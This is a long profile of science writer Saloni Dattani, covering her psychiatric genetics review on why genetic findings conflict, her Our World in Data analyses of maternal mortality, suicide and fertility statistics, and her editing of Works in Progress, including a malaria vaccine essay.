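# Saloni Dattani: psychiatric genetics, Our World in Data, Works in Progress and Hard Drugs

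## Career path and doctoral research in psychiatric genetics

Saloni Dattani is a science writer and editor who trained as a geneticist. She studied biomedical sciences at Imperial College London before moving into behaviour genetics, according to the podcast Everything Hertz. In 2020 she co-founded the online magazine Works in Progress. She joined the data publication Our World in Data as a researcher in 2021 and became a project lead on health, according to her profile there (*Saloni Dattani*). She has since left that post, and Works in Progress now lists her as a founding editor, the author of the newsletter Scientific Discovery, the host of the podcast Hard Drugs and an adviser to the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025).

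Dattani took her doctorate jointly at King's College London and the University of Hong Kong, and it overlapped with the first years of *Works in Progress* and of her job at Our World in Data. She belonged to the Social, Genetic and Developmental Psychiatry Centre in London and the Li Ka Shing Faculty of Medicine in Hong Kong, according to King's College London's *Saloni Dattani highly commended for Royal Statistical Society Award* (2022). Her research group was King's Statistical Genetics Unit, which had about 20 people and was led by Cathryn Lewis.

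Dattani presumably received her PhD between July 2022, when she was still a candidate, and 19 October 2023, when the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Saloni Dattani on Malaria Vaccines and Missing Data in Global Health* (2023) introduced her as holding it. King's College London's profile page, *Saloni Dattani*, still lists her as a research student and gives no thesis title or year. An old Our World in Data team page mentions an earlier graduate degree in psychiatric genetics but not where she took it.

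Her main statement on the field from those years is a review article in the journal *Genetic Epidemiology*, which contains no new data. In *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics*, Dattani, Howard and colleagues (2022) examined why genetic studies of the same trait often give different answers, and when agreement between them deserves trust. Her co-authors were Lewis, David Howard and Pak Sham, who works in the psychiatry department in Hong Kong. Howard came to King's in 2019 after a doctorate at Edinburgh and, according to King's College London's *David Howard*, now studies sex differences in depression. The paper credits Dattani with the conception, literature review and writing, all three co-authors with revision, and Howard and Lewis with a share of the design, so the argument can fairly be read as mostly hers.

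### Genome-wide association studies and polygenic scores

Much of psychiatric genetics rests on the genome-wide association study, which tests very many genetic variants, one by one, for a statistical link with a trait or disease. Most of the variants are single-letter differences in DNA. A person has zero, one or two copies of a given version, and researchers estimate how much the trait changes, on average, with each extra copy. Nearly all of these effects are tiny. Adding them up gives a polygenic score, one number per person:

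score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

Here x is the number of copies the person has at each variant and β is the estimated effect per copy.

These scores often predict poorly in people unlike those in the original study. If a score from a European sample does poorly in an Asian one, the genes might have different effects in the two populations, perhaps because the environment changes what they do. Or the original researchers might have identified variants that are only near the ones that affect the trait. Dattani and colleagues wanted a way to tell such explanations apart.

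Many results that seem to conflict are actually compatible. Researchers commonly declare that a finding failed to replicate because it was statistically significant in one dataset but not in another. Suppose one study estimates an effect of 25 and another estimates 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first estimate is statistically significant, but the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of about 14, and a difference of that size often arises by chance.

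### Power, the winner's curse and linkage

Low statistical power, meaning a poor chance of detecting a real effect, is the best-studied reason for conflicting results. Power depends on the size of the sample and of the effect, and in genetics also on how common the variant is. If a variant has frequency p in a randomly mating population, the number of copies people carry has a variance of 2p(1−p). This is 0.5 when p is 50% and only 0.095 when p is 5%, so a study of the rarer variant needs roughly five times as many people for the same power. A variant with the same effect in two populations can therefore be detected in one and missed in the other because it is rarer there.

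Low power also exaggerates the effects a study does detect, which geneticists call the winner's curse. A genome-wide study runs so many tests that researchers usually keep only results with a p-value below 0.00000005, which means an estimate about 5.5 standard errors from zero. A variant whose true effect is 3 standard errors can pass this threshold only if luck raises the estimate by more than 80%. When another team repeats the study without that luck, the estimate shrinks, perhaps below the threshold, even though the biology is the same. Small samples, rare variants and weak effects all make this worse. Researchers can compensate by shrinking their estimates statistically or collecting more data.

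Linkage disequilibrium causes a different problem. Variants that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so a variant that has no effect on a disease can still predict it, because it is often inherited with one that does. Which variants are inherited together depends on a population's history, so the association may disappear in another population. This is part of the reason that scores from European data predict much less well elsewhere. These differences can also help identify the variant responsible, because a variant whose association holds in several populations with different linkage patterns is more likely to be causal.

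Larger and more varied samples help with all of these problems, and the field has been getting them. In January 2025, King's College London's *Global study pinpoints genes for depression across ethnicities* (2025) announced a depression study that Lewis co-led. According to the NIHR Maudsley BRC's notice of the same title, the study included more than five million people in 29 countries, one in four of them of non-European ancestry, and linked 700 variants to depression, almost half of them new.

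### Effects that really do differ

Results sometimes differ because the effects themselves differ, as Dattani and colleagues illustrate with the HIV drug abacavir. The drug causes a serious allergic reaction in some patients, and the risk is much higher in people with the genetic variant HLA-B\*57:01. The variant is an effect modifier, meaning that it changes the drug's effect. In a multicentre trial, researchers randomly assigned patients either to genetic screening, with no abacavir for those who tested positive, or to treatment without screening. The rate of confirmed reactions was 2.7% without screening and 0% with it.

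The drug will therefore look more dangerous in some populations than in others, purely because more people there have the variant. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all carriers react and nobody else does. If 6% of patients in one population are carriers and 1% in another, then 3% and 0.5% will react, even though the drug has the same effect on carriers in both. Meta-analyses have found no difference between ethnic groups in how strongly the variant is associated with the reaction, but the variant is rarer in Hispanic and African populations, so screening is less useful there.

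Abacavir is an unusually clear case, because the effect is large and there was an experiment. The evidence is less clear for the Scarr-Rowe hypothesis that genes account for more of the differences in educational attainment among well-off children than among deprived ones. Twin studies have supported it in some countries and not in others. Perhaps the range of deprivation is too narrow to reveal the effect in the countries where studies haven't supported it. The pattern might also be noise, because detecting that one factor changes the effect of another takes far more data than detecting the effect itself.

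### Causal diagrams and the case of height

The review uses causal diagrams to distinguish these possibilities. In these diagrams, each variable is a point and each arrow means "causes". The arrows represent the researcher's assumptions, and their direction determines which variables the researcher should adjust for.

Take confounding, a misleading link between two things that arises because a third thing causes both. In genetics the third thing is very often ancestry. The geneticist Graham Coop has a thought experiment about tea. Put some made-up numbers on it: in one population 80% of people have a certain variant and 70% drink tea, while in another 20% have the variant and 30% drink tea. The variant has no effect on anybody's taste. Pool equal numbers from both populations and 62% of carriers drink tea, against 38% of non-carriers. The diagram is

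variant ← population → tea drinking

and the remedy is to compare people within each population, where the link vanishes.

Nobody would fall for the tea version. Height was harder. Several teams found that variants associated with being tall were unusually common in Northern Europe, and concluded that natural selection had favoured height there. All of them took their effect estimates from GIANT, a project that pooled height studies from many European cohorts. Later teams repeated the analysis with estimates from UK Biobank, a single and more homogeneous collection of British volunteers, and the excess of height-increasing variants failed to reappear. They also found that the GIANT estimates tracked statistical summaries of ancestry. The standard corrections had left some confounding behind, a little at each variant, and adding up a great many variants had turned it into an apparent discovery.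 (Coop and Jeremy Berg were authors of one of the original papers and of one of the papers that undid it, which is to their credit.)

Part of the review's argument is that agreement among the early height papers was very weak evidence, because they shared a source and therefore its errors. Consistent results are reassuring only to the extent that the studies could have gone wrong in different ways.

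Confounding can also hide a genetic influence. Twin researchers estimate heritability, the share of the differences in a trait that is associated with genetic differences, by comparing identical with fraternal twins. The simplest estimate is twice the difference between the two correlations. If identical twins correlate at 0.8 and fraternal twins at 0.4, heritability is 0.8. But people tend to choose partners who resemble them, which makes fraternal twins more alike genetically but can't do the same for identical twins. If this raises the fraternal correlation to 0.45, the estimate drops to 0.7, and the other 0.1 is wrongly attributed to the shared home.

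### Selection bias

Selection bias is a distortion that arises when people's inclusion in a study depends on the things it measures. It is less intuitive than confounding, and the review explains it with a university that admits anyone who is strong academically, good at sport, or both. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants. Half are academically strong, half are good at sport, and the two traits are unrelated.

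| | Good at sport | Not good at sport |
|---|---|---|
| Academically strong | 250, admitted | 250, admitted |
| Not academically strong | 250, admitted | 250, turned away |

Among the applicants, 50% of the academically strong are good at sport, and so are 50% of the rest. Among the 750 students who get in, it is still 50% of the academically strong, but 100% of the rest, since sport was their only way in. Anyone who studied only the students would find that academic ability and sporting ability work against each other. The admissions office created that pattern. In the diagram both arrows point inward,

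academic ability → admission ← sporting ability

and the variable in the middle is a collider. Adjusting for a confounder removes a false association. Adjusting for a collider, or studying only people who share one value of it, creates one. That is why the direction of the arrows matters so much, and why the habit of adjusting for every variable to hand is a bad one.

Large genetic datasets rely on volunteers, who can differ from the wider population. UK Biobank participants are older, more often female, better educated and better paid than the British population. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) warned in *Collider scope* that large health studies may be unrepresentative because of who joins and who drops out.

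Nicola Pirastu and colleagues found a way to detect this. Sex depends on the X and Y chromosomes, so variants on the other chromosomes (the autosomes) should be equally common in men and women. But some weren't, both in UK Biobank and in data from 23andMe, the consumer DNA-testing company. The most natural explanation is that those variants influence traits that affect participation differently in men and women. Variants associated with more education were more common in women in 23andMe, but more common in men in UK Biobank. This would be contradictory if it reflected human biology, but it makes sense as a result of who signed up, since the two recruited people in different ways.

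The same mechanism can affect a sound study. Among people with schizophrenia, those with certain large structural changes in their DNA tend to have lower polygenic scores for the illness, whereas among people without it the correlation is positive. The negative correlation need not have a biological cause. Both factors raise the risk of schizophrenia, so a patient without one is more likely to have the other, as in the example of admitted students. Dattani and colleagues point out that studying only patients would produce this correlation even if none existed in the population.

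Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong number. Dattani was still raising this problem after she left Our World in Data. In a podcast interview with Jim O'Shaughnessy, *The Hidden Bottleneck Holding Back the Future of Medicine*, she says UK Biobank's participants tend to be highly educated and healthy, which limits what researchers can learn from it about how drugs affect sick people.

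### Measurement

A measurement artefact is a difference or trend in the data that comes from how people define or record something, rather than from a real change. Psychiatric genetics is prone to these because it needs enormous samples, which are expensive to diagnose carefully. If doctors sometimes label schizophrenia as bipolar disorder, or vice versa, the two conditions will look more alike genetically than they are, and each will look less heritable. Cohorts with the same diagnostic habits will share this bias, which is another way studies can reach the same wrong result.

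The questionnaire can also be the problem. Many studies measure alcohol use disorder with a ten-item form called AUDIT, which asks how much people drink and what trouble it causes. Answers about trouble were associated with other psychiatric problems, as expected, but answers about consumption were associated with higher social status and fewer psychiatric problems. Travis Mallard and colleagues traced much of this to one question about how often people drink. In many places, drinking often is a sign of being well off, so a genetic study of the total score will partly pick up genetic associations with being well off.

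### The remedies and their weak point

Dattani and colleagues discuss many remedies. Negative controls, such as the sex test, apply the usual analysis to a case where the effect is impossible, so finding one anyway indicates bias. Within-family designs compare relatives, typically siblings, who share their ancestry and much of their upbringing, which removes much unmeasured confounding. However, these designs have less statistical power and don't address misdiagnosis.

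Researchers usually address selection bias by weighting participants. They estimate each person's probability of having joined and weight that person by its inverse, so someone with a 2% chance of joining counts as 50 people and someone with a 5% chance counts as 20. This requires good information about what drives participation, including for people who didn't join. It also works only if everyone had some chance of joining. In the university example, weighting the students can't account for the 250 applicants with neither strength, because none of them are among the students.

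When doubt remains, researchers can calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away a result. One such measure, the E-value, is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), where RR is the observed risk ratio. For a doubled risk, the E-value is about 3.4, so the confounder would have to be linked to both the supposed cause and the outcome by risk ratios of at least 3.4 to account for the whole result. Researchers still have to judge whether such a confounder is plausible.

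Nearly everything on the list depends on the researcher's judgement, and that is its weak point. Choosing what to adjust for requires a causal diagram, but working out that diagram is a large part of what the research is for. A missing arrow gives a wrong answer without warning. Negative controls help, but only if the researcher is right that the effect is impossible. The review acknowledges this, and its tables repeatedly note that a method requires knowledge of the subject. It argues that researchers make causal assumptions whether or not they draw them, and that drawing them lets other people dispute them. That seems right, but it makes the diagrams more useful for debating causes than for settling the debate. The review also doesn't estimate how often each problem occurs. Its cases show that these problems happen, but not whether confounding or participation does more damage in a typical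 study.

Randomisation avoids much of the difficulty, which is why the abacavir result is so much more secure than the others. In Then Do Better's *Saloni Dattani*, an interview with Ben Yeoh, Dattani said that researchers using observational data have to understand the confounders and how people come to receive a treatment, while a randomised trial lets them sidestep many of those questions. Researchers can't run such a trial on genes themselves, because they can't assign people their genes.

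Dattani told O'Shaughnessy that she left research partly because scientists have to do everything themselves, from finding participants to writing code to presenting at conferences. She had told Yeoh that she enjoyed reading past research, summarising it and writing manuscripts, but didn't much like coding or going out to find collaborators. At Our World in Data she could do the research and writing while specialist colleagues extracted and cleaned the data.

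## Global health, mortality and COVID-19 data

Dattani was explaining health statistics to general readers well before she finished her doctorate. In 2020, the opinion site UnHerd published five of her articles on COVID-19. The first, on 17 March, was about why the British government had changed its approach. The other four covered the disease's heavy toll on ethnic minorities, the wait for a vaccine, "Covid denialism" and the prospects for eradication.

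### Vaccination in pregnancy

Dattani (2021) argued in the New Statesman that pregnant women were at unusually high risk from COVID-19 but were unusually unlikely to have been vaccinated. Her article, *The crisis in Covid vaccine messaging is leaving pregnant women unprotected*, was published on 17 December 2021, as the Omicron variant was spreading through Britain. Pregnant women with COVID-19 were three times as likely as other women with the disease to need intensive care, and about 70% more likely to die. During the earlier Delta wave, around a quarter of the young and middle-aged women in critical care with COVID-19 were pregnant or had recently been, and 99% of that group were unvaccinated.

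That last number is hard to interpret without the uptake figures, because most pregnant women were unvaccinated. Fewer than 10% of women who gave birth in June 2021 had received a vaccine, rising to 22% by September. Using 15% as a rough middle value, about 15% of the pregnant women in critical care would have been vaccinated if the vaccines did nothing, but only 1% were. This implies that a vaccinated woman's risk was about 6% of an unvaccinated woman's, which fits the article's statement that vaccination cuts severe disease by more than 90%. NPEU, a perinatal research unit at Oxford, gives nearly the same figures from an international study, with 98% of the UK's critical care cases unvaccinated and 22% uptake in England.

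Some of the difference could be confounding. In summer 2021, 27% of pregnant women in the richest areas had received a vaccine, against 8% in the poorest, and 18% of white women against 6% of black women. But only an enormous confounder could produce a difference as large as the one in the first sentence. Confounding is more of a worry for the safety studies Dattani cites, which found no increase in miscarriage, preterm birth, stillbirth, low birth weight or foetal abnormalities. Better-off women tend to have healthier pregnancies, and this could hide a small harm.

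She also argued against the rumour that the vaccines make the body attack syncytin-1, a protein in the placenta. The virus barely resembles the protein, and researchers found no antibodies against it when they tested vaccinated people. She wanted vaccination centres near antenatal clinics and a vaccine updated for Omicron as soon as possible, because waiting for people to take three doses of the old one would lead to deaths. The government's vaccine advisers had made pregnant women a priority group the day before, which she thought should have happened much sooner.

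The Royal Statistical Society highly commended the article in July 2022 in its category for best statistical commentary by a non-journalist. According to King's College London, the judges were impressed that it was so accessible while still statistically rigorous.

### The post at Our World in Data

By then Dattani was also working at Our World in Data. By her account, this came about by accident when she asked Hannah Ritchie, a researcher there, to write for *Works in Progress*, and Ritchie agreed and asked whether Dattani would like to work at Our World in Data. Dattani began part-time in 2021, on health topics including mental health, and went full-time after her doctorate. She left in August 2025 to join *Works in Progress* full-time.

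Our World in Data became widely known for its COVID-19 statistics, but little of that work appears to have been Dattani's. The articles on her profile there cover topics including polio, depression, influenza and guinea worm, and none is specifically about COVID-19. She is the first of five authors named on the site's general page *Pandemics* (Dattani, Rodés-Guirao and colleagues, 2023), and she selected the COVID-19 death toll for an article on pandemics in history.

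Much of what she wrote there is about how a statistic comes into being, and what goes wrong when readers don't know.

### The pregnancy checkbox

In *The rise in reported maternal mortality rates in the US* (Our World in Data, 2024), Dattani argues that the rise was largely a measurement artefact. Reported maternal mortality in the United States more than doubled between 2003 and 2017, from 0.4 to 0.8 deaths per 100,000 women, while rates in France, Canada and the UK were stable or falling slightly. American news outlets covered the rise as a worsening crisis.

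Under the international definition, a maternal death occurs during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause that the pregnancy produced or worsened. Deaths from accidents and unrelated illnesses don't count. Death certificates miss many maternal deaths. A doctor might not know that a woman who died of heart disease was pregnant, or might be unable to judge whether she would have lived had she not been pregnant. The manual that sets the definition therefore recommended adding a checkbox to death certificates to record whether the woman was pregnant or had recently been.

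Four American states added a pregnancy checkbox to death certificates in 2003, and the last states did so in 2017. If a certifier ticked it for a woman aged 10 to 54 who had died of a medical condition, a largely automated system coded the death as maternal, regardless of what else was on the certificate. In the average state, reported maternal mortality rose from 10 to 20 deaths per 100,000 births when the state adopted the checkbox, and then stayed level.

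The slow national rise follows from the staggered adoption. In a simplified country where every state makes exactly that jump, and a share s of births takes place in states that have the box, the national figure is

10 + 10s

It climbs from 10 to 20 as s goes from 0 to 1, even though no state has a rising trend before or after its own jump. Statisticians at the National Center for Health Statistics, the federal body that compiles the data, estimated what would have happened if all the states had adopted the box at once, or if none had. In both cases, they found no change between 2003 and 2017.

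The pregnancy checkbox helped identify maternal deaths that certificates used to miss, but it also added false ones. In a check of four states, about 21% of the certificates with a ticked box belonged to women who had not been pregnant. Errors were especially common for girls under 15 and women over 45. Hardly any women who die in their late forties are pregnant, so even rare errors can outnumber the true cases. If 50,000 women of that age die in a year and certifiers tick the wrong box for 0.2% of them, that adds 100 false maternal deaths. By comparison, a maternal mortality rate of 10 per 100,000 births would mean only 400 deaths in total among four million births. Since 2018, the coding system has ignored the box for women over 45.

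Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about the trend. K. S. Joseph of the University of British Columbia and colleagues found that maternal mortality had held steady over two decades and was similar to that in other developed countries, according to Axios' *Maternal death rates may be sharply overstated* (2024). Deaths from obstetric complications had fallen, according to the Washington Examiner's *Maternal mortality crisis may be greatly overstated by measurement change, study finds*. Dattani relied partly on earlier work by Joseph, and all of them used American death certificates, so their conclusions aren't wholly independent.

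Part of the rise may still be real. Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Oxford, Brown and Columbia attributed 66% of the increase between 2000 and 2019, or 6.8 deaths per 100,000 births, to the checkbox, according to the University of Oxford (2025). That implies a total increase of about 10, with about 3.5 not explained by the checkbox. Flaxman nevertheless describes the two decades before the pandemic as showing "remarkably little change". The sharp rise in maternal deaths in 2021 was certainly real, and Brown University's *U.S. maternal deaths doubled during COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) describes increases in nearly every age and racial group. By 2023 the rate was back to roughly its earlier level. Dattani states at the top of her article that it covers only 2003 to 2017, so it gives no grounds for dismissing the pandemic deaths.

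The true level is harder to establish than the trend. Ignoring the checkbox would bring back the old undercount. Taking 21% off the later figure of 20 leaves about 16, which would mean the old certificates missed more than a third of maternal deaths. This estimate is crude, because four states may not represent the country and some women who were pregnant died of something unrelated. But it suggests that 10 was too low and 20 too high. A flat trend also doesn't prove that all is well, and the racial disparities in maternal mortality are visible with or without the change in measurement.

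### Three sources for suicide

Suicide statistics are worse than those on American maternal deaths, where researchers could at least compare each state before and after a known change. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that there are about 727,000 suicides a year, but many countries have no usable records to support their part of the estimate. Dattani's August 2024 article for Our World in Data, *How do global statistics on suicide differ between sources?*, compares the three main datasets.

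| Source | Where its figures come from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WHO Mortality Database | Death certificates, from countries that register at least 65% of deaths with a cause | No data for many countries, and suicides recorded as something else |
| Global Burden of Disease study | A statistical model that combines certificates, hospital records and surveys | Relies on other places and years where data are missing |
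| WHO Global Health Estimates | Adjusted certificates where at least 80% are usable, and mostly the Global Burden of Disease model elsewhere | Old assumptions about misclassified deaths, plus the model's own weaknesses |

Death certificates are a doubtful record of suicide. Depending on the country, a doctor, a coroner, a judge or the police may decide whether a death was suicide. Some countries treat suicide as a crime or don't offer it as an option on the form, and families may have strong reasons to keep quiet. The definition isn't obvious either, since it requires evidence that the person intended self-harm, but not that they intended to die.

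To address this, both sets of estimates reclassify some deaths from categories such as "injuries of undetermined intent" as suicides. The result depends heavily on the share reclassified. In a country with 1,000 recorded suicides and 500 undetermined deaths, reclassifying 20% of the undetermined deaths gives 1,100 suicides, and reclassifying 60% gives 1,300. The WHO bases its adjustment on a 2006 study, which may not apply to other countries or later years.

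The sources can therefore show trends in different directions. Venezuela's reported suicide rate has declined since the 2000s, but in both sets of estimates it has stayed level or risen. Researchers believe South Africa's reported rates are far too low. India has no reported rate in the WHO database, so its national trend is known only from estimates.

Agreement between the WHO and Global Burden of Disease estimates isn't very reassuring either. Where a country lacks good death certificates, the WHO mostly adopts the Global Burden of Disease figure, so the two will match because they share a source, as the early height studies did. The estimates can also mislead anyone studying causes, because the Global Burden of Disease model uses alcohol consumption and depression, among other things, to predict suicide where data are thin. A researcher who finds that its estimates rise with alcohol consumption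 may only be rediscovering what the modellers put in.

Dattani still thinks reported figures are useful for following trends in wealthier countries, as long as those countries don't change how they classify deaths. For poor countries, she doesn't favour any of the three, which seems right because there is so little to check them against.

### Birth rates and the timing of births

Rich countries register births very well, and the trouble with fertility statistics is mostly in how people interpret them. People often read the total fertility rate as the number of children women eventually have. In Our World in Data's *Why the total fertility rate doesn’t necessarily tell us the number* (2025), Dattani and her colleague Lucas Rodés-Guirao explain why this reading is mistaken.

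Write f(a, t) for the number of births per woman aged a in year t. The total fertility rate adds these up across all ages in a single year:

TFR(t) = f(12, t) + f(13, t) + … + f(55, t)

The completed cohort fertility rate instead follows the women born in one year, c, through their lives:

CCFR(c) = f(12, c + 12) + f(13, c + 13) + … + f(55, c + 55)

Most people have the cohort rate in mind when they think about fertility rates. The total fertility rate describes a hypothetical woman who experiences a single calendar year's birth rates at every age, so it changes whenever women start having children earlier or later.

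In one of the article's examples, women always have two children on average. A frightening event in 2023 leads half of the women who would have given birth that year to wait until 2024, except for those in their last fertile year. The total fertility rate drops from 2.0 to 1.1, rises to 2.9 the next year and then returns to 2.0, even though women in every generation still have two children on average. Japan had a similar sharp drop in 1966, when many couples avoided having a child because the year was considered unlucky in astrology.

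A gradual delay is harder to spot. Imagine again that every woman has two children, but that the average age at birth rises by 0.1 years each year. In any calendar year, women then get through only nine-tenths of a year's worth of their births, and the total fertility rate reads

2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8

It stays there as long as the delay continues. *Total fertility rate*, a definition from the French demographic institute INED, also says that postponing births lowers the rate even if completed fertility doesn't change.

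The standard correction divides the observed rate by one minus the yearly rise in the average age, so 1.8 / 0.9 gives back 2.0. Dattani is slightly sceptical of it. In Tremlett and salonium's *AMA* (2025), an online question session where Dattani used the name salonium, the psychologist Julia Rohrer, who had commented on a draft of the article, asked what people should use instead. Dattani replied that an average can miss important changes among the youngest and oldest mothers. If some women have children earlier and others later, the average age may not change, and the formula will correct nothing. She pointed out that the range of ages at which American women gave birth widened after the baby boom. Another option is to count a generation's births up to age 40, say, and project the rest, but fertility treatment is making late births more common and so harder to project.

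The two rates have moved very differently in Sweden. Its total fertility rate has risen and fallen repeatedly since the middle of the twentieth century, while successive generations of women had children later and later but still had about two each. In Spain, women had children later and also had fewer. But Sweden's total fertility rate was down to about 1.5 in 2022, and nobody yet knows how much of that fall is due to women delaying births. Full figures for women born in 1990 won't exist until 2045. A falling rate and the possibility of delay are therefore equally weak evidence about whether women will have smaller families.

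Dattani advises starting from the question being asked. Someone planning school places, for example, needs the actual number of births, because a postponed birth means one fewer child in that year's intake, whether or not the parents have a child later.

### Death tolls of past pandemics

No birth or death statistics exist for most of history. In Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023), Dattani describes four ways researchers estimate pandemic death tolls. They compare deaths with the number expected in a normal year (excess deaths), compare the population before and after the pandemic, model the spread of the disease, or add up the recorded deaths, which usually gives far too low a total.

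Each method counts something slightly different. The figure of 48 million deaths in the Americas after 1492 is the fall in population from about 54 million before Columbus to 5.6 million in 1600, so it includes deaths from war and slavery as well as disease. For the Black Death, Dattani gives a toll of about 50 million people, or 50–60% of Europe's population, based on two recent histories that draw on parish, tax and court records. Her notes also cite estimates of around 40%. The records come from parts of Spain, Italy, France and England, so historians have to extrapolate to the rest of Europe.

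For COVID-19, she uses *The Economist*'s estimate of 27 million excess deaths by November 2023, because the magazine kept it up to date and documented its method well. The alternatives stopped at the end of 2021, by which point *The Economist* estimated 17.8 million, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which runs the Global Burden of Disease study, 18.2 million, and the WHO 14.8 million. She calls these similar, which is fair for this subject, although the highest is 23% above the lowest.

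### Cancer and smoking

In her newsletter *Scientific Discovery* in April 2025, Dattani disputed the claim that cancer mortality has fallen mostly or almost entirely because fewer people smoke.

British figures support her, at least for women. Cancer death rates fell by 37% in middle-aged men and 33% in middle-aged women, according to Cancer Research UK's *Cancer deaths plummet in middle aged people* (2024). Lung cancer death rates fell by 53.2% in men but only 20.7% in women, so death rates from women's other cancers as a group must have fallen by more than 33%. Cervical cancer death rates fell by 54.3%, and much of that decline is credited to screening. Treatment has also helped. Five-year survival of childhood leukaemia in the US rose from about 60% in 1975 to about 90%, according to Semafor's *Cancer death rates are falling* (2025), and smoking can hardly explain that.

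Smoking still has a large effect on cancer mortality. The American Cancer Society's *ACS Research Highlights* attributes 85% of American lung cancer deaths to cigarettes, and the share of American men who smoke fell from 51.2% in 1965 to 13.2% in 2022. Smoking also causes other cancers, so lung cancer alone understates its effect. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that the decline in cancer mortality is almost entirely due to reduced smoking. Whether smoking accounts for more or less than half of the decline probably depends on the country, the sex and the period.

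### The guide to data visualization

Dattani published a long guide to making charts in December 2025. Its practical advice includes keeping text horizontal, labeling lines directly instead of using a legend, and splitting a crowded chart into panels. She also wants a chart to make sense on its own, because people will share it without the article.

Accurate charts can still mislead. Dattani once made a chart of how much more common suicide is among people with various mental illnesses, but never published it. The bars around each point were confidence intervals, which show how precisely researchers know the average, but readers took them for the range of risks that different people face. For example, if recovery times have a standard deviation of 10 days, a study of 10,000 patients will estimate the average to within about 0.2 days, while individual patients will commonly differ from it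 by 10 or 20. Dattani replaced the chart with one showing the actual percentage of people in each group who died by suicide.

Dattani recommends publishing the data and code behind every chart and pays readers who find errors in her posts. A week before she planned to submit her own thesis, she noticed an impossible result in one of its charts and traced it to a coding mistake that had also affected part of a chapter.

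### The Demographic and Health Surveys

Since 1985, the Demographic and Health Surveys have interviewed people in more than 90 low- and middle-income countries about child and maternal health, income, water and sanitation, roughly every five years in each country. USAID, the US government's aid agency, paid for most of the surveys until the Trump administration ended the funding in February 2025. At the time, surveys were under way or due in about 23 countries, and data collection was already complete for some of them.

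Dattani put the cost at around $40 million a year and listed the programme among the aid projects she most wanted restored. Researchers also use the surveys to estimate population sizes and fill gaps in models for places without records, so losing the surveys would damage other statistics, including those published without any mention of them. The damage would be slow to show, because the models would keep producing estimates after the surveys stopped, with less and less data to support them.

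In July 2025 she was hopeful that someone would pay to complete the interrupted surveys, but less sure about the long term. She suggested ways to save money, such as shortening the questionnaires, dropping some regional surveys, or putting certain questions to only a random part of the sample. All of these have drawbacks. For example, asking a quarter as many people doubles the margin of error, so a survey that could have detected a 10% fall in child deaths might only detect a fall of 20% or more.

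## Founding and editing Works in Progress

Dattani and Sam Bowman came up with the idea for *Works in Progress* as a magazine for long articles on science and economics. Ben Southwood and Nick Whitaker founded it with them, and it launched in August 2020, according to Everything Hertz. Dattani commissioned *How we fixed the ozone layer* from Hannah Ritchie for an early issue, and that request led to Dattani's job at Our World in Data.

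The online payments company Stripe bought the magazine in 2022, according to The Narrative's *Sam Bowman (Head of Publishing @ Stripe)*. The founders wrote in *Works in Progress* that they had editorial independence and would generally avoid subjects in which Stripe might have a direct interest. Bowman, Southwood and Whitaker went full-time, while Dattani, who was finishing her PhD, worked part-time for both the magazine and Stripe's book publisher, Stripe Press. As a commissioning editor there, she recruited new authors and worked with them on books and other long pieces, according to Big Think.

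A print edition followed in November 2025, with six issues a year for $100 in the United States or £75 in Britain. It carries the articles from the main website and some that appear only in print. Bowman is now editor in chief, Southwood is executive editor and Dattani is founding editor. She edits other people's articles, writes long essays and presents the magazine's podcast, Hard Drugs.

Dattani also writes a Substack newsletter, *Scientific Discovery*. It began as a weekly selection of new research that could improve people's lives, and now also includes longer arguments, such as one about smoking and cancer. She thinks too little data-driven journalism from poorer countries reaches a global audience, and she wrote a post on snakebites partly to help change that.

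### Settling the structure early

During the online question session in July 2025, someone asked Dattani which lesson had most improved the articles she edits. She said it was to work out the structure early. She and the author decide what readers need to know first, how each point leads to the next and how to get the main message across. The author then knows what research is still missing and what to drop. Such early involvement surprised one participant, who had assumed that editors received a nearly finished piece.

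This prevents a lot of wasted work, but an author who has agreed on an outline may go looking for material that fits it, so the outline has to be easy to abandon. For her own writing, Dattani talks to friends and family about the subject and notes what they find hard to understand.

### The malaria vaccine essay

In *Why we didn’t get a malaria vaccine sooner* (2023), Dattani, Siddhartha Haria and the economist Rachel Glennerster asked why it took 141 years to get from the discovery of the malaria parasite to a vaccine. They argue that the parasite was an unusually difficult target, but that a lack of money and urgency also delayed the vaccine by many years. Most of the essay is history, with a policy proposal at the end.

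A mosquito injects the parasite in a form called a sporozoite, which soon reaches the liver and hides inside its cells. There it changes shape and multiplies into thousands within about a week. The parasites then invade red blood cells and multiply again until the cells burst. A vaccine against sporozoites has to work very quickly, because a single parasite that reaches the liver can be enough to cause disease. The parasite also has more than 5,000 genes, and its surface proteins change from stage to stage, so it wasn't obvious which proteins a vaccine should contain.

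Researchers also had no convenient animal to test vaccines on. In 1948, two scientists in the Belgian Congo found a malaria parasite in a thicket rat, but laboratories abroad couldn't get mosquitoes to transmit it. In the early 1960s, Meir Yoeli and Jerome Vanderberg noticed in the original papers that the rats caught malaria in forests at 18 to 21°C, while other laboratories had been working at about 30°C. At the cooler temperature, mosquitoes transmitted the parasite, and Yoeli and Vanderberg published the result in 1964. More people working on malaria might have spotted the detail sooner, so even this delay was only partly biological.

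Progress was quicker after that. In 1967, Vanderberg, Ruth Nussenzweig and colleagues injected mice with sporozoites weakened by X-rays, then exposed them to infected mosquitoes. Malaria developed in 37% of the vaccinated mice and 90% of the unvaccinated mice, an efficacy of 59%. The team later identified the sporozoite protein that the antibodies attacked, which became the basis of the RTS,S vaccine. In 1997, the vaccine protected six of seven volunteers who let infected mosquitoes bite them.

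### Twenty-three years of trials

A vaccine normally goes through three phases of clinical trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage in a small group, usually of healthy adults. Phase 2 includes more people, often those the vaccine is meant for, and tests for an immune response and early signs of protection. In phase 3, researchers randomly assign thousands of people to the vaccine or a comparison and count how many in each group fall ill.

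Vaccines take about eight years on average to get through this process. RTS,S took 17 and cost more than $550 million, compared with $100–200 million for recent rotavirus vaccines. It then had to go through pilot studies. The table also includes an interruption from before RTS,S existed.

| Period | What slowed the work |
|---|---|
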